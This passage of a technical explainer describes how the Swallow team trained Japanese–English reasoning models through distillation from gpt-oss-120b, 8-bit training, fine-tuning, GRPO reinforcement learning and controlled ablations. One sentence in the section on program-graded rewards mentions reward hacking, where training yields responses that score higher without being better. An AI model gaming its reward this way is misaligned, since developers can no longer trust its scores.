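The prompts came from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and chatbots, on subjects from programming to creative writing. The team kept the users' messages and replaced the chatbots' replies. Nvidia's Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1 supplied problems in mathematics, science and programming. The dataset already included traces by DeepSeek-R1, but the team generated new ones with a teacher model it chose itself. The team also translated prompts from both collections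 into Japanese.

The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, then generated a trace and a response for each prompt. Okazaki shows part of a trace for a problem about finding the smallest possible total number of pens in 49 non-empty packages that each hold a different number. The teacher calculates the sum of the first 49 positive integers, 49 × 50/2 = 1,225, then checks the wording of the problem for further constraints before settling on the answer. A model can learn from text like this how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is.

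All the traces are in English, even when the prompt and response are in Japanese. This is because gpt-oss generated them, and it reasons in English whatever the language of the prompt. Qwen3 Swallow therefore learned from the same English reasoning as GPT-OSS Swallow, although its starting models came from another company.

| Prompts | Prompt language | Trace language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
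| Mathematics, science and code | English | English | 2,300 |
| Mathematics, science and code | Japanese | English | 2,100 |
| General conversation | English | English | 800 |
| General conversation | Japanese | English | 1,400 |

Okazaki does not state the unit of length, but it is almost certainly tokens. If the average example had about 2,000 tokens, the 63 billion tokens in the GPT-OSS Swallow mixture would be about 30 million examples, including any repeats. The supervised fine-tuning that followed used only 1.1 million examples from the same two datasets.

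Separate work by members of the team supports using gpt-oss as the teacher for conversation. In *Improving Instruction-Following Response Quality by Distilling a Large Language Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Mizuki and colleagues found that training a model on gpt-oss responses together with their reasoning traces made its replies substantially more useful.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. The team used 8-bit numbers for the largest calculations, the matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers. Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors can do these up to twice as fast in 8 bits, but with much less precision. The team chose the E4M3 format, which has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and three for the digits. Fujii gives the example of 0.395264, which becomes 0.394531 in the usual 16-bit format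 and 0.40625 in E4M3.

The limited range of E4M3 is a greater problem than its rounding. Its largest number is 448 and its smallest above zero is about 0.00195. Software therefore multiplies the values by a scaling factor before converting them, so that the largest becomes 448, and divides by the same factor after the calculation. The older method uses one factor for a whole tensor (a table of numbers such as a layer's weights or input). A single unusually large value can then make the factor so small that small values round to zero.

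Suppose a tensor contains 0.0112, 0.009, 0.002 and an outlier of 4,480. To bring the outlier down to 448, the software has to divide every value by 10, which turns the three small values into 0.00112, 0.0009 and 0.0002. E4M3 has no values between 0 and 0.00195, so the first rounds up to 0.00195 and the other two round down to 0. Multiplying by 10 again gives 0.0195 in place of the original 0.0112 and leaves the other two at 0.

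Per-block scaling divides the tensor into small blocks, each with its own factor, so an outlier affects only the values in its own block. If the three small values are in a different block from the outlier, the software can multiply them by 40,000 to get 448, 360 and 80. E4M3 can represent 448 and 80 exactly and rounds 360 to 352. After division by 40,000, the values are 0.0112, 0.0088 and 0.002.

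These outliers cause more problems in larger models. Fujii reports that continual pre-training of Llama 3 70B with one scaling factor per tensor became unstable before 100 billion tokens and lowered the model's scores. The 2026 runs were two to four times that length. Block scaling is harder to implement, partly because training multiplies the same matrices sometimes along their rows and sometimes along their columns, so the software has to prepare a separate 8-bit copy for each.

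According to Swallow LLM, the method made continual pre-training 20% faster, so a run that would have taken twelve days takes ten. The gain is much smaller than the 8-bit hardware's twofold speedup because the software must also calculate scaling factors, and other parts of training stay at higher precision. Fujii puts the practical limit of the gain on these processors at about 30%.

### How much computation the stage needed

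A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, continual pre-training took about 4 × 10²² operations for Qwen3 Swallow 32B and about 1.3 × 10²² for GPT-OSS Swallow 120B. The larger model took less than a third as much computation, despite training on twice as much text, because it uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. This was about a quarter of the computation the team used for its first 70B model in 2023.

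In their code experiments, Fujii and colleagues measured 530 trillion operations per second on each H100. At that speed, training the 32B model would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, not counting any speedup from 8-bit training. Okazaki lists a standard price of 3,300 yen per hour for an eight-GPU machine on ABCI 3.0, so the run would cost roughly 9 million yen. The team may not have paid that price, since ABCI's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発* lists the work under a special programme to accelerate development.

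Preparing the data can take as much computing time as the training itself. Rewriting the first SwallowCode for style took an estimated 23,703 GPU-hours, slightly more than the estimate for the 32B run, and the second pass took additional time, though the data can be reused for many models. Staff time is harder to estimate. Fujii says a third of the time spent on the Swallow project went into maintaining training software. One fault in an Nvidia library slowed learning, and he warns that such faults may not show up in experiments with models of under a billion parameters.

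## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After continual pre-training, the models could already hold a conversation and reason before answering because the data mixture included reasoning traces. The two remaining stages, supervised fine-tuning on more examples written by gpt-oss-120b and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, used far less text.

### The fine-tuning set

The team took all the fine-tuning examples from datasets it had already used in continual pre-training, leaving out conversations that contained personal information. The model cards from Swallow LLM and the Swallow Project give the total number of examples and the number of chats. For Qwen3 Swallow, the number of technical problems is calculated by subtracting the number of chats from the total.

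| Model | Japanese chats | English chats | Technical problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B and 120B | 300,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B and 32B | 300,000 | 300,000 | about 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 300,000 | 300,000 | about 1.5 million | 2.1 million |

Okazaki's slides list 110M and 210M examples, a hundred times as many. This is almost certainly a conversion error, because Japanese counts in units of 10,000 (万) and writes 1.1 million as 110万 and 2.1 million as 210万. The team does not explain why the 8B model received an extra million examples. Starting from a base model cannot be the whole reason, because the 30B-A3B also started from one and received only 1.1 million.

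Fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, but usually only the tokens of the trace and the response count. For an example with L such tokens, training reduces the loss

loss = −(1/L) Σₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's token at position t. Before the division by L, a token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The strongest corrections therefore come where the model would have written something different from the teacher.

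Okazaki reports that this stage improved performance only slightly, because the models had already seen the same data. At the average lengths he gives, 1.1 million examples contain about 1.8 billion tokens. GPT-OSS Swallow had already trained on about 63 billion tokens of this kind, about 35 times as many.

The details of fine-tuning may also matter less when reinforcement learning follows. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to several differently fine-tuned versions of a 30B mixture-of-experts model. After long, stable training, all of them reached about the same level. However, the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours in total, and a shorter run might preserve more of the original differences.

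### Rewards from a program

Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the teacher's text even when that text leads to a wrong answer, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends only on whether the model's own answers are correct. For example, the answer to the asymptote problem from the introduction is 5. The model writes several responses to the problem, say eight, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A program extracts the final answer from each response and assigns a reward of 1 if it is 5 and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The updated model repeats the process on new problems.

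A program can grade the responses, so neither a person nor a second language model has to. Developers often avoid using a language model as the grader because training can lead to responses that score higher without being any better, a problem known as reward hacking. A program is harder to exploit in this way, but it has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. For *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University made answers easier to check by using a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c.

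The program checks only the final answer, so it gives the full reward to a trace that reaches the correct answer, 5, despite a faulty step, and no reward to one that is sound until a mistake in the last line.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the training method needs a baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. The Swallow team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO doesn't need this second network because it compares each response's reward with the rewards for other responses to the same problem. It raised the scores of DeepSeek's 7B model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

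For a group of n responses with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

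| Correct responses out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight responses are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, although generating the responses took as much computation as usual. The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

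The choice of 1 and 0 as rewards, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also makes, does not affect the advantages. DAPO used +1 and −1. For two correct responses out of eight, these rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The update then increases the following quantity, averaged over the problems in a batch:

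J = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

Lᵢ is the length of response i in tokens. In the ratio rᵢₜ = pᵢₜ/qᵢₜ, pᵢₜ is the probability of token t in response i under the current weights, and qᵢₜ is its probability under the weights that generated the response. Dᵢₜ measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β scales this term.

The ratio starts at 1 but drifts because developers usually generate a large batch of responses, split it into smaller ones and update the weights after each, so the later ones come from a slightly outdated model. A few tokens could then change the model drastically, so the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, typically 0.8 and 1.2. If the advantage is +1.73 and the ratio is 1.5, the unclipped product is 2.60 and the clipped one is 2.08. The formula takes the smaller value, which no longer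 depends on p, so the token has no further effect on the update.

The Swallow team made five changes to this method. Swallow LLM names them without giving their settings, so the settings below come from other work.

### Clip-Higher and Dynamic Sampling

Clip-Higher addresses a loss of variety. In early runs with plain GRPO, the DAPO researchers found that the responses to some problems soon became nearly identical, which leaves little to compare. They attributed this partly to the upper limit on the ratio. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is no limit at all. Common choices can thus become near-certain while unusual ones, which might open up a new approach to a problem, hardly gain. Clip-Higher uses separate limits:

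clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂), with ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.28

The rare token's probability can now rise to 0.0128 before clipping. The difference is small for one batch but adds up over hundreds. The researchers did not change the lower limit because widening it would let training push the probability of unwanted tokens to zero, which would reduce variety again.

Dynamic Sampling removes the groups that teach nothing. It keeps a problem only if

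0 < number of correct responses < n

and the software continues to sample problems until the batch is full. These wasted groups become more common as a model improves. If each response has a 50% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. At 95%, about two thirds of them are. Without the filter, the useful part of each batch would shrink and the updates would become noisier.

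The extra sampling takes computation, but the DAPO researchers reached the same accuracy sooner with it than without it. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% when trained with plain GRPO and 50% when trained with their full system. Dynamic Sampling accounted for eight points of the 20-point gain and Clip-Higher for two. The researchers added the techniques one at a time, so these figures partly depend on the order.

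### Removing the KL term

The term βDᵢₜ holds a model close to its reference, normally the version from before reinforcement learning. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. GRPO calculates it for each token as

D = x − 1 − ln x

where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The Swallow team removed the term, which amounts to setting β to zero.

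The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, makes sense when reinforcement learning should change a chatbot's conversational style and nothing else. DAPO argues that learning to reason at length requires a model to move far from that starting point, so the penalty hinders training. Removing it also means the software doesn't have to run a reference model on every response.

Removing this term was particularly risky for Swallow because this stage trained the models only on mathematics, and nothing else in the objective protected their Japanese ability. But Qwen3 Swallow 8B's scores for translation and knowledge of Japan hardly changed.

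### Truncated Importance Sampling

Reinforcement learning usually uses one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate responses quickly and another, such as Megatron, to calculate the updates. Both use the same weights, yet they give slightly different probabilities for the same token, mainly because of rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up through the model's layers.

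Let g be a token's probability according to the generating program. As before, q is its probability under the same weights according to the training program, and p is the probability after some updates. Zheng, Lin and colleagues write the total mismatch as

p/g = (q/g) × (p/q)

GRPO's ratio r covers only p/q, the effect of updating the weights. It ignores q/g, the difference between the programs, and so treats the responses as if the training program had generated them. Truncated Importance Sampling (TIS), which Feng Yao and colleagues proposed in August 2025, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

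w = min(q/g, C)

where C is a fixed upper limit. With C = 2, a token for which the generating program gave 0.04 and the training program 0.02 counts half. If the figures are 0.01 and 0.03, the full correction would be 3, but the token counts only double. The limit makes the correction less exact, but it prevents a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update.

TIS does not always keep training stable. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), all at Institute of Science Tokyo, used it to train a 1.5B model in bf16, and both runs diverged. Switching to fp16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, solved the problem even without TIS.

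They also found that the number of updates per batch matters. When they generated responses to 512 problems and updated the weights after every 32, a 1.7B model's responses became shorter and its test scores fell, despite TIS, while the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened. Training remained stable when they used each batch of 64 for a single update. The Swallow team does not say which number format or batch sizes it used for reinforcement learning, though these choices may matter as much as TIS.

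### Replaying the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can have a large effect. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates those with the highest scores. Suppose it activates two of four experts. If the generating program calculates scores of 2, 1.001, 1.000 and 0, it uses experts 1 and 2. If the training program calculates 2, 1.000, 1.001 and 0, it uses experts 1 and 3, and the output may be quite different. This problem affects GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B, but not the dense 8B and 32B models.

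In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and passed the resulting text, about 20 million tokens, through Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' output distributions was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B.

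Their remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the generating program used and makes the training program use the same ones. The weight of expert i in a layer's output becomes

hᵢ = mᵢ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ mⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where mᵢ is 1 if the generating program chose the expert and 0 if it did not, and sᵢ is the score from the training program. In the example above, training would use experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The choice is fixed, but the scores still come from the training program, so the router can continue to learn. Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075, close to that of the dense model, and slowed training by only about 3%. Without replay, one of their GRPO runs collapsed after 120 steps.

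Routing also changes when training updates the weights. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that each update changed about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same response. Their method, Routing Replay, records the experts the training program itself chose before the updates and keeps them fixed until the next batch. This prevents the updates from changing the routing within a batch, but does not address the initial disagreement between the two programs.

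Swallow LLM's page on GPT-OSS Swallow lists "Routing Replay", while its page on Qwen3 Swallow lists "Rollout Routing Replay". Both pages cite the paper by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, which describes only replay across updates. However, both pages and Okazaki's slides describe the method as matching experts between training and inference. That description fits Rollout Routing Replay, so the team probably used it for both families.

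Okazaki calls the replay effective but gives no comparison with and without it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that some form of replay, combined with clipping, was necessary for stable training of their 30B model when they made several updates per batch. They also note that replay fixes the choice of experts during training, whereas the router chooses freely in use, so training optimises a slightly different model from the one people will run. *PR2* (2026) reports that replay removed the worst instability on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but some fluctuations remained late in training, as the recorded choices became outdated.

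### Problems, rewards and the token limit

For the licence-checked mathematics problems from Dolci-Think-RL-7B, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, not on the clarity of the explanation or the quality of the Japanese. The team also hoped to improve performance in science and programming, and scores in both rose.

The team ran reinforcement learning with slime, an open-source program that it had to adapt for gpt-oss. The team limited each response to 24,576 tokens, not counting the prompt. This is three quarters of the 32,768 tokens used in the earlier stages, but more than ten times the average length of the technical examples in fine-tuning, so the models had ample room to reason for longer.

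A response that reaches the length limit has usually not given a final answer, so a program that checks only the answer would mark it wrong. Marking it wrong discourages a model from repeating itself endlessly, but also penalises sound reasoning that needed more space. When the DAPO researchers excluded such responses from the training update, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. Swallow LLM mentions neither measure.

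It also does not mention DAPO's change to how the loss is averaged over tokens. The original GRPO formula divides each response's total loss by its length, Lᵢ, so every response has equal weight. Each token in a wrong 24,000-token response therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a wrong 2,400-token response, which makes long, repetitive failures hard to suppress. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight.

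Nohara and colleagues found the original formula unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same problem varied greatly in length. The formula worked well on a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The Swallow models had also learned from long traces before this stage, so the choice of formula may have mattered less for them.

### How long a model should reason

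Okazaki reports that the reasoning traces became longer during reinforcement learning while accuracy on AIME rose. It is tempting to conclude that longer reasoning is better, but Nohara and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point. They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them also on programming, with various penalties for length. One method, the Adaptive Length Penalty, uses the reward

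R = c − β × L × max(a, 1/n)

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, L is its length, and a is the share of correct responses to the problem. The parameter β, unrelated to the one in GRPO, sets the strength of the penalty. Long responses lose more on easy problems, where they are less likely to be needed.

On many of the tests, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a length penalty, when they averaged over 12,000. However, Qwen3-1.7B did about as well without a penalty as with the best one, and on the harder AIME 2025 both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the greatest length tested.

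On the 1.5B model, the decline remained when the researchers doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens, so it was not merely due to responses running out of space. Models with strong length penalties still did worse than the others when trained for the same amount of time, even though this allowed them more updates.

Sampling each problem 16 or 64 times, depending on the test, gave a better explanation. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. Suppose a model with short responses solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 40%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second in half of its attempts. Its average accuracy is 65%, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. With longer responses, it might solve the two in 65% and 45% of attempts and rarely repeat the same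 wrong answer. Its average accuracy falls to 55%, but its most common answer is now right on both problems.

Longer reasoning may thus suit users who sample many responses and take a majority vote, while those who ask only once may be better off with a model that stops sooner. The best length also differed between models and tests, so the figure of 6,600 tokens from a 4B model can't be assumed to apply to Swallow models of 8B to 120B. The Swallow team included no explicit length penalty in its reward and has not published a comparison of versions trained to reason at different lengths.

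## The developers' controlled experiments

The released models combine so many choices that their scores alone can't show which ones mattered. The team tested several of these choices separately on 8B models, which are small enough to train repeatedly. *蒸留による日英推論型大規模言語モデル構築戦略の探索* (Mizuki, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The team fine-tuned the same model in ten ways, varying the language of the prompts, the subject, the teacher model and whether the examples included reasoning traces.

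### The ten conditions

Before fine-tuning, the developers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 52 billion tokens of Japanese, English, mathematics and code. The mixture was similar to that used for the released models but contained no reasoning traces. The resulting model answered questions directly, without reasoning at length, so any traces it wrote later were a result of the fine-tuning.

The technical examples covered mathematics, science and programming. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 or from gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers ran at medium or high reasoning effort. They used gpt-oss-120b at medium effort for all the chats. Every trace was in English, including those for Japanese prompts.

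| Condition | Technical examples | Chats | AIME | Japanese MATH-100 | Japanese GPQA | Reasoning failures on Japanese GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.150 | 0.758 | 0.375 | – |
| 1 | 500,000 English, gpt-oss medium | – | 0.379 | 0.859 | 0.426 | 3% |
| 2 | 500,000 Japanese, gpt-oss medium | – | 0.378 | 0.862 | 0.458 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.5 million English, R1 | – | 0.632 | 0.579 | 0.266 | 82% |
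| 4 | 500,000 English, R1 | – | 0.505 | 0.645 | 0.317 | 67% |
| 5 | Same as 4 | 100,000 Japanese | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.391 | 16% |
| 6 | Same as 4 | 100,000 English | 0.508 | 0.818 | 0.402 | 19% |
| 7 | Same as 4 | 100,000 Japanese, no traces | 0.525 | 0.686 | 0.373 | 0% |
| 8 | – | 50,000 in each language | 0.152 | 0.816 | 0.388 | 9% |
| 9 | 500,000 English, gpt-oss high | – | 0.434 | 0.872 | 0.453 | 42% |
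| 10 | 250,000 English, R1, and 250,000 Japanese, gpt-oss medium | 50,000 in each language | 0.471 | 0.859 | 0.449 | 3% |

AIME here means the 60 English-language competition problems from 2024 and 2025. MATH-100 has 99 mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. The full study used 16 tests, nine in Japanese and seven in English.

A reasoning failure is an output without the marker that closes the reasoning trace. The evaluation program then searched the unfinished trace for an answer, so a failure could still count as correct. The paper gives one set of scores per condition, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

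### Reasoning transfers from English to Japanese

In condition 1, the model learned only from English prompts, traces and responses. Its AIME score rose from 0.150 to 0.379, or from 9 problems out of 60 to about 23. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 1.3% to 29.6%. Its scores on four technical and academic tests in Japanese rose by 5 to 10 points, although the fine-tuning data contained no Japanese.

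Condition 2 used Japanese prompts and responses, and most scores hardly changed. The Japanese GPQA score was 3.2 points higher than in condition 1, but this is only about 14 of 448 questions. Mizuki and colleagues conclude that reasoning transfers between the two languages and that technical examples in Japanese add little. The scores may be similar partly because the traces were in English in both conditions, so the model learned the same way of working through a problem.

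Before fine-tuning, the model had already trained on technical problems with R1's answers, but not its reasoning traces. These made up 13.7% of the text in the model's continual pre-training. A model that had never seen such answers might need more fine-tuning to reach the same scores.

Learning to reason did not help with translation or knowledge of Japan. Translation scores fell in all ten conditions. JamC-QA scores fell in nine and rose by half a point in condition 6. Longer reasoning can help a model combine facts, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

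Training on R1's examples particularly hurt translation from Japanese to English. The score, which measures overlap with a human translation, dropped from 0.224 to 0.099 in condition 4 and 0.038 in condition 3. Fewer than 1% of the outputs were reasoning failures, so something else must have caused the drop, but the paper does not identify it. Adding chats in either language brought the score back above 0.2.

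### Longer traces cause more reasoning failures

The model did better on AIME, an English competition mathematics test, after training on examples from R1 (0.505, condition 4) than on examples from gpt-oss at medium effort (0.379, condition 1). But R1's examples averaged 9,300 tokens, compared with 2,300 for gpt-oss, and the model trained on them often failed to stop reasoning. On Japanese GPQA questions this happened 67% of the time, and the model did worse than before fine-tuning.

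Tripling the English R1 data raised the AIME score from 0.505 to 0.632 and the LiveCodeBench score from 0.362 to 0.458. It also reduced reasoning failures on AIME from 34% to 29%. On GPQA in Japanese, however, failures rose from 67% to 82%, and the score dropped to 0.266, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Conditions 1 and 9 give the clearest evidence on trace length. They used the same teacher and kind of data, but in condition 9 gpt-oss reasoned at high effort, and the average trace grew from 2,300 to 7,700 tokens. The failure rate rose from 10% to 55% on AIME and from 6% to 74% on LiveCodeBench. AIME scores still improved, from 0.379 to 0.434, while LiveCodeBench scores fell from 0.296 to 0.204. An unfinished trace is more likely to contain a usable number than a complete program, which may explain the difference.

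The teachers' traces suggest how the model learns this behavior. On the problem about pens in 49 packages, R1 finds the correct total, 1,225, but keeps looking for a smaller one, even after writing "I think I'm overthinking." At high effort, gpt-oss gives the answer several times and raises a new doubt about the question after each. A model trained on such text may learn to keep reconsidering its answer without learning when to stop.

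The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Before fine-tuning, the model's perplexity was 2.74 on the English technical examples from gpt-oss at medium effort and 2.00 on the longer ones from R1 and from gpt-oss at high effort. The longer text was easier to predict, probably because it repeated phrases.

A statistical analysis of nine of the conditions also linked longer traces to more failures on most of the English tests, though nine data points are few for separating the effect of length from that of the teacher. Length is not the only factor, since R1's examples were longer than those from gpt-oss at high effort but led to fewer failures on AIME (34% against 55%). The results still support the team's decision to have the released models learn from gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

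### Chats stabilise reasoning

Condition 5 added 100,000 ordinary Japanese chats with traces to the data from condition 4, which included R1's technical data. The score on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.685 to 0.840 as failures fell from 50% to 4%. Reasoning on technical questions in Japanese also became more stable, with failures on GPQA dropping from 67% to 16% and the MATH-100 score rising from 0.645 to 0.812.

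English chats (condition 6) improved the Japanese technical scores about as much as the Japanese chats did. However, they lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of English science questions, from 0.504 to 0.442 and raised its failure rate there from 10% to 29%. The Japanese chats did not have this side effect, and the paper does not explain it.

Chats could not replace technical examples. In condition 8, the model trained only on chats scored 0.152 on AIME, almost the same as before fine-tuning. Condition 10, which combined both kinds of data, both languages and two teachers, did well on nearly everything, though 35% of its AIME traces never ended.

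### Chats without traces stop the model reasoning in Japanese

The study's most practical finding comes from comparing conditions 5 and 7. Both used R1's technical examples and 100,000 Japanese chats. The only difference was that the researchers removed the traces from the chats in condition 7.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Chats with traces (5) | Chats without traces (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese MATH-100 | 0.758 | 0.812 | 0.686 |
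| Japanese MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 0.542 | 0.604 | 0.530 |
| JHumanEval (programming) | 0.707 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
| M-IFEval-Ja (following instructions) | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.425 |
| Japanese MT-Bench | 0.666 | 0.840 | 0.760 |
| AIME, in English | 0.150 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| MATH-500, in English | 0.776 | 0.938 | 0.938 |

Without traces in the Japanese chats, the model lost its gains on technical questions in Japanese but kept them in English. The failure rate fell to zero on eight of the nine Japanese tests, but only because the model had stopped writing traces and so could not leave one unfinished.

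This could happen because every English prompt in condition 7's training data came with a trace, and every Japanese prompt came with an immediate response. The language of the prompt was therefore enough to predict whether a trace would follow.

The subject of the prompt would have been an equally good guide to whether a trace was needed, because all the examples with traces were technical and all those without were chats. However, the model seems to have relied mainly on the language. It did not write traces for Japanese mathematics problems, but it often did for English conversations, and 25% of its English MT-Bench outputs were unfinished traces. Japanese MT-Bench was a partial exception, as 10% of those outputs were also unfinished traces.

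A small amount of data was enough. The chats made up a sixth of the examples but only about 2.5% of the tokens, because R1's traces were long. The missing traces were also short, averaging about 200 tokens.

Some of the damage must have another cause, because the model did not reason before fine-tuning either, yet fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.758 to 0.686 on Japanese MATH-100 and from 0.433 to 0.345 on JamC-QA. R1 works through the problem in its trace and then writes up the result, so the model may have learned to show less working in its response, even when no trace came before it.

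Okazaki's seminar slides illustrate the same finding with conditions 1 and 7, a less suitable pair. Condition 1 used gpt-oss as the teacher and included no chats, so the missing traces are not the only difference between the two. This pair shows a 17-point fall on Japanese MATH-100, compared with 13 points in the controlled comparison. Most of the apparent 15-point rise on AIME comes from changing the teacher to R1.

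Adding chats without traces to R1's technical data raised the Japanese MATH-100 score from 0.645 (condition 4) to 0.686 (condition 7). When a model's reasoning fails as often as it did in condition 4, answering directly can be better than trying to reason.

Many developers have Japanese fine-tuning data that predates reasoning models. Mizuki and colleagues advise adding reasoning traces to such data before training a reasoning model on it. The Swallow team did this for its 2026 models.

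### The unreleased first version of Qwen3 Swallow

The public version numbers of Qwen3 Swallow begin at 0.2, and the model card describes v0.1 only as a skipped version number. According to Swallow LLM, the team held v0.1 back because its reasoning in Japanese was shallow and its traces were unfinished.

The model in condition 7 had similar faults. It did not reason on most Japanese tests, and it left 36% of its traces unfinished on AIME. Training on chats without traces could therefore have caused the problem in v0.1, but the team has not given a cause or published that version's training data. Other explanations are possible, such as too few Japanese examples with traces.

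### Reasoning data in continual pre-training

All ten conditions began with a model that had seen no reasoning traces during continual pre-training, and even in the most stable condition, the model failed to finish 9% of its AIME traces. Okazaki reports failure rates of 10% to 40% on AIME when the team introduced traces only at fine-tuning. When the continual pre-training data included traces, failures declined steadily during training, and the model remained stable after fine-tuning.

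This is the main experimental support for making examples with traces 15% of the training mixture. Okazaki considers including these examples easier than correcting the problem through reinforcement learning, where making the model more stable tends to lower its scores.

It is less clear whether the timing or the amount of data made the difference. Qwen3 Swallow was trained on about 31 billion tokens of examples with traces during continual pre-training, whereas condition 1 had only about 1.2 billion. The amount probably matters somewhat, since tripling R1's data reduced failures on AIME and LiveCodeBench. To separate the two effects, the team would have to train two models on the same examples, one during continual pre-training and the other afterwards.

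The sampling temperature also affects the failure rate. At temperature 0, a model that starts repeating itself is unlikely to stop. The Swallow Project stopped using that setting for reasoning models on its leaderboard, partly because of unfinished reasoning. Random sampling does not prevent all failures, since they still occurred in the ten-condition study, which used a temperature of 0.6 for most tests.

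### What each training stage added

The team also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the three published stages of Qwen3 Swallow 8B. According to Swallow LLM, continual pre-training improved almost every score, including those for competition mathematics and programming. The model already wrote reasoning traces after this stage. Its scores on JamC-QA and translation stayed about the same through the remaining stages, so its new knowledge of Japan and better translation came from continual pre-training.

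The ten-condition study supports this conclusion. Its continual pre-training used only a quarter as many tokens and no reasoning traces, but still raised scores by 7 points on JamC-QA and 6 points on translation into Japanese. The gains therefore do not depend on the model learning to reason. But both training mixtures combined web pages, synthetic questions and parallel text, so neither experiment shows which of these the model learned from.

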